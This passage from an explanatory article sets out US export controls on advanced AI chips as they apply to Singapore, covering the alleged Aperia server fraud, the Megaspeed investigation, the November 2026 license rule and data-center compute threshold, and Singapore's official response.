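Singapore's trade ministry and customs agency had given businesses similar advice in a joint advisory a month earlier. BIS could back its advice with penalties for breaking US license requirements, but a local company that ignored Singapore's advisory faced little legal risk at home unless someone had lied or broken another Singaporean law.

Prosecutors allege lies of this kind in the case that began with the arrests of February 2025. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three officers of the Aperia group of companies conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to deceive Dell, Super Micro Computer and Asus, allegedly by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The man who controlled another company, Luxuriate Your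 Life, allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that his company would keep its servers and lease them out.

The alleged lies started within weeks of the October 2023 rules that required sellers to ask whether buyers had Chinese parent companies. The timing is suggestive, but the charges police have described are for false statements to suppliers, not for breaking US export controls. Chua (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, went to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia. A conviction would show that the suppliers had been deceived about the end user, but it would not by itself show that any chips reached China.

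Investigators have looked at 22 people and companies in the case, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), which announced charges against Aperia International's chief financial officer on April 2, 2026. In July, prosecutors charged companies for the first time and added money laundering to the accusations against the three Aperia officers. They allege that one officer put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house worth S$55 million, which police have barred him from selling. As of July 1, the four people charged had not entered pleas, according to ChinaTechNews's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud and money laundering charges* (2026).

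The Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) announced further charges on November 13, 2026, bringing the total to five people and six companies. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the two new companies allegedly obtained 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, beginning in May 2024. If each server held eight H100s, a common arrangement, that would be about 7,300 chips, or 15% of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to Singapore for three years.

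The prosecution also suggests that the American guidance could have an effect in Singapore under existing Singaporean law. BIS encourages suppliers to get written statements about who will use their servers and where, and a false statement could give Singapore's prosecutors evidence of fraud.

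## The November 2026 license requirement for Singapore

On November 19, 2026, the United States began requiring a license for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt. The same rule restricts data centers anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A Singapore-owned company now needs a license to buy the chips for its own use, but BIS did not bring back the old allocation of about 50,000 H100s.

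### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS promised a replacement when it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025. *Post-Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*, a commentary by the law firm Baker Botts, mentions reports that the administration was drafting new limits on AI chip exports. It says Malaysia and Thailand were attracting more scrutiny because of surging chip shipments and heavy investment in data centers. Singapore was apparently under discussion at some point too. According to *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026), Semafor reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held off on including Singapore more than once, and gave way only when his department faced criticism.

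In the meantime, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled technology over the internet, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Three days later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened controls by moving some chip exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review.

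On May 31, BIS confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries still needed a license to receive advanced chips. The rollback of the AI Diffusion Rule had left this unclear, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* mentions Singapore as one place where such subsidiaries needed a license.

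In July 2026, BIS moved the United Arab Emirates from two restricted country groups to A:5, a group of favored partners, but limited its access to AI chips to approved entities. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) reports that BIS cited the country's status as a US Major Defense Partner and its commitments to protect sensitive technology. Four months later, BIS tightened controls on Singapore, naming it directly in a license requirement even though it was outside the restricted groups.

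### The license for chips sent to Singapore

The new requirement covers exports and reexports to the five countries and transfers within them. It applies to both the chips and servers containing them. Morrison Foerster reports that recipients are excluded if they or their ultimate parent company are headquartered in the United States, and that the seller has to report transactions with them to BIS. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

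If a Singapore-owned company wants 1,000 H100s to run a chatbot for a local bank, its supplier now needs a license, even if no Chinese company will use the chips. An American cloud company in Singapore could receive 100,000 H100s without one. If the American company later sold its old chips to the Singapore-owned company, that sale would also need a license, because it would be a transfer within Singapore to a company without an American parent.

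The AI Diffusion Rule had also favored American companies, but it let companies from 18 partner countries apply for universal validated end user status. The new exclusion covers only American companies. A Japanese or French cloud company now needs a license for its Singapore data center, just as a local company does.

How much the requirement restricts Singapore depends on how BIS treats applications. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, applicants could expect approval until their country reached its allocation and refusal afterwards. The Singapore government's description of the new rule, in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026), mentions neither a presumption of approval or denial nor a limit on quantity. Morrison Foerster's summary of the main changes does not mention a national cap either. If there is no cap, BIS could license more than 50,000 H100s over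 three years or very few, and Singaporean companies would have no allocation to plan around.

Small buyers may be worse off than under the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let each receive about 1,700 H100s a year after a simple notification. BIS repealed several of that rule's license exceptions, and the one Morrison Foerster lists as surviving is for manufacturing. A university that wants a few servers therefore appears to need a license. It could still rent computing power from an American cloud company in Singapore, since the new limits on remote access apply only to customers from China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries. Harithas expected much the same dependence on American providers from the AI Diffusion Rule.

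The requirement should affect Nvidia's large Singapore billings less, because it depends on where the chips go, and most of the products Nvidia bills to Singapore ship elsewhere.

### When the rule took effect

BIS released the rule on November 16, although its press release is dated November 15. The rule took effect on November 19, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as Morrison Foerster wrote that day. Garekar (2026), in the Straits Times article *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, incorrectly reported that it would take effect 90 days after publication.

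The 90-day grace period is for data centers that were already providing "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. They have until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Under the rule, those that don't get one may "face future export restrictions". Exporters to Singapore had no general grace period, though some shipments already on their way are exempt for 30 days.

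BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, so the details could still change.

### Chinese customers and the 12 million TPP threshold

The second part of the rule applies to data centers in every country, including those of American companies. Suppliers need a license if they know that their chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

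The threshold equals about 758 H100s at 15,824 TPP each, or about 95 eight-chip servers. In newer B200s, it equals about 333 chips. This is far below the size of a cluster for training the most advanced models, and less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let an ordinary Singaporean buyer import each year through small orders.

BIS counts "linked data centers" together, so a company can't avoid the threshold simply by splitting chips among them. Data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If a Singaporean operator rents a Chinese company 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Malaysia, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is about 12.7 million, which exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide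 to these customers from the rest.

The control also applies to later changes in use. A Singapore data center that received its chips for local customers may need a license before it rents them to a Chinese company, even if someone else placed the original order. Building American chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the control either. US rules often disregard a small share of American content in a foreign product, but BIS does not allow that here if someone in the supply chain knows of the prohibited use.

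BIS made an exception for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Garekar cites TikTok's operations in Singapore as a business that could benefit. This is clearer than the May 2025 guidance, which left cloud companies to judge whether a customer's model might serve military purposes. For most other models, cloud companies now mainly need to establish who owns the customer and how much computing power it uses.

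Garekar writes that all data centers in Singapore will have to audit their clients' direct and indirect ownership. That is a little too broad, since a small data center with no links to others may not have 12 million TPP to rent out. Larger operators have good reason to check, because a Chinese customer using a Singaporean shell company could otherwise take them over the threshold without their noticing, and BIS would ask whether they had ignored the warning signs.

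### Megaspeed and the gap in the older rules

Before this rule, a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an H100 could often rent one abroad, because BIS did not regulate computing power provided over a network. BIS now controls the chip according to what the data center will do with it, though it has not declared that renting out a chip is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as narrowing the earlier position without entirely overturning it.

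This gap drew attention because of Megaspeed International, a data center operator based in Singapore. According to Garekar, companies like Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centers throughout Southeast Asia. *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports an accusation that Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and rerouted them to China. Stan reports a different accusation, that Megaspeed rented American chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centers. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

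These accusations differ legally. Sending H100s to China without a license was already against US law. But Garekar says that before November, it was not illegal for data centers in the region to provide computing power to Chinese companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. That fits BIS's old opinions, but the US government may not fully agree. In May 2025 it warned that some training for Chinese customers might need a license, and Morrison Foerster says the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

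Singapore's police and customs agency began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations when buying servers. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that the two agencies gave a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information to the police, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs said the police had found insufficient evidence that she had committed offenses relating to Megaspeed. The investigation of the company continued, and American authorities were conducting their own.

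In June 2025, BIS officials visited Megaspeed in Singapore to inspect its goods and documents and check whether it was using the chips as declared. Such a visit can establish that no one has moved the servers to China. It is less useful for detecting remote access, because a customer in China can use chips that are where the buyer said they would be. To detect such use, inspectors need to know who the customers are and who owns them.

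### The arguments for and against the rule

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to align controls on remote access with existing controls on chip shipments. This is a strong argument for the control on data centers. If the United States wants to keep Chinese companies from training advanced models on H100s, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Shenzhen or Singapore. Renting leaves Washington some influence because an operator can cut off a customer, but the operator first has to know what the customer is doing.

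The press release says much less about why every non-American buyer in Singapore should need a license, and it does not mention any of the five countries. The rule says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

There is still a reasonable case for licensing, because it lets BIS examine the buyer before the chips leave. Under the 2023 rules, BIS relied on sellers to discover hidden Chinese owners, and Singaporean prosecutors allege that several buyers lied to their suppliers about who would use the servers. The Star's *US imposes export restrictions on three M'sia-based entities* (2026) reports that Washington also put seven Southeast Asian entities on a trade restriction list in November over concerns that advanced computing products were reaching unauthorized users.

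But a license requirement for all of Singapore also burdens companies that have no Chinese customers. If the main problem is Chinese companies renting chips, the worldwide control on data centers already addresses it. The five-country requirement is better suited to stopping smuggling, though would-be smugglers are also likely to lie on a license application. BIS would still have a chance to catch them, but all other applicants would face delays.

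Garekar reports that the requirement creates a two-tier market in Singapore, in which local and other non-American operators face strict licensing while American cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google are exempt. The exemption is easy to defend on security grounds, because the US government has more power over companies based at home. It also gives American companies a considerable commercial advantage, because customers will often choose an American provider that can install new chips at once over a local one that is waiting for a license.

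Experts quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* (2026) warned that the rule could damage reputations and dampen the region's AI ambitions. Debets (2026) is more optimistic in *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, arguing that companies that put their affairs in order now will have a head start in becoming trusted traders. That head start may help a careful Singaporean company against a careless one, but it does not help much against an American competitor that needs no license.

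BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in Stan's report on the rule. Because BIS did not write the rule, companies and governments may find it harder to learn how BIS will apply it.

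### Singapore's response

Within hours, Singapore's digital development and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and US officials, and exploring how to facilitate "trusted access for Singapore companies". They did not publicly ask Washington to withdraw the requirement.

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, used the same phrase at a conference in San Francisco. Teo said Singapore was home to about 6,000 American companies and did not accept companies that broke other countries' laws. She was encouraged that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were continuing to set up activities in Singapore. All three are American or have American parent companies, so they can use the exclusion, and their presence gives little indication of how local companies will fare.

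Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 17 that the new measures would have some effect on transshipment but that Singapore could manage it. He was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centers used in Singapore. These made up only about 1% of the chips Nvidia sold, so there would be fewer to check, which could make the problem more manageable for both governments.

Wong offered to help American authorities carry out checks if they had concerns, as Singapore had done at Megaspeed. He repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but promised "clear and firm" action against businesses that used the country to get around them. The offer lets American inspectors do some checks that Singapore's law does not require of its own officials. Wong did not say whether it included access to data centers' customer records, which would make it more useful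 under the new rule.

Singapore's home affairs ministry had complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro. Teo declined to discuss the complaint. On November 17 she met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the two sides acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation". They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements to let Singapore's users keep access to advanced American technology.

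Singapore has reason to reach an arrangement soon. Under the rule, according to Stan, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible penalties include import restrictions, new license requirements and additions to the Entity List. Wong Pei Ting (2026) reported in *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that, a week after the meeting with Kessler, the prime minister said Singapore was working with the United States on enforcement and should not be "used and abused" as a conduit.

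Malaysia asked Washington for a list of companies that had bought Nvidia chips so that it could enforce the restrictions, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* (2026). With that list, Malaysian officials could look for diversion themselves, whereas Wong's offer relies more on the Americans to say where they want to look.

### Three buyers under three sets of rules

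| Buyer in Singapore | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | From May 2025 | From November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company | With UVEU approval, up to 7% of its computing power | No license or cap for ordinary use | No license to receive chips, but monthly reports; license needed above 12 million TPP for Chinese customers |
| Singapore-owned data center | Small orders, a share of the national allocation, or a separate limit as an NVEU | No license or cap for ordinary use | License needed to receive chips; Chinese customers also count towards the 12 million TPP threshold |
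| Chinese-owned company | License needed to buy chips, with a presumption of denial | License still needed to buy; renting largely uncontrolled, with a warning about military uses | License still needed to buy; renting above 12 million TPP also requires one, except for some recommendation systems |
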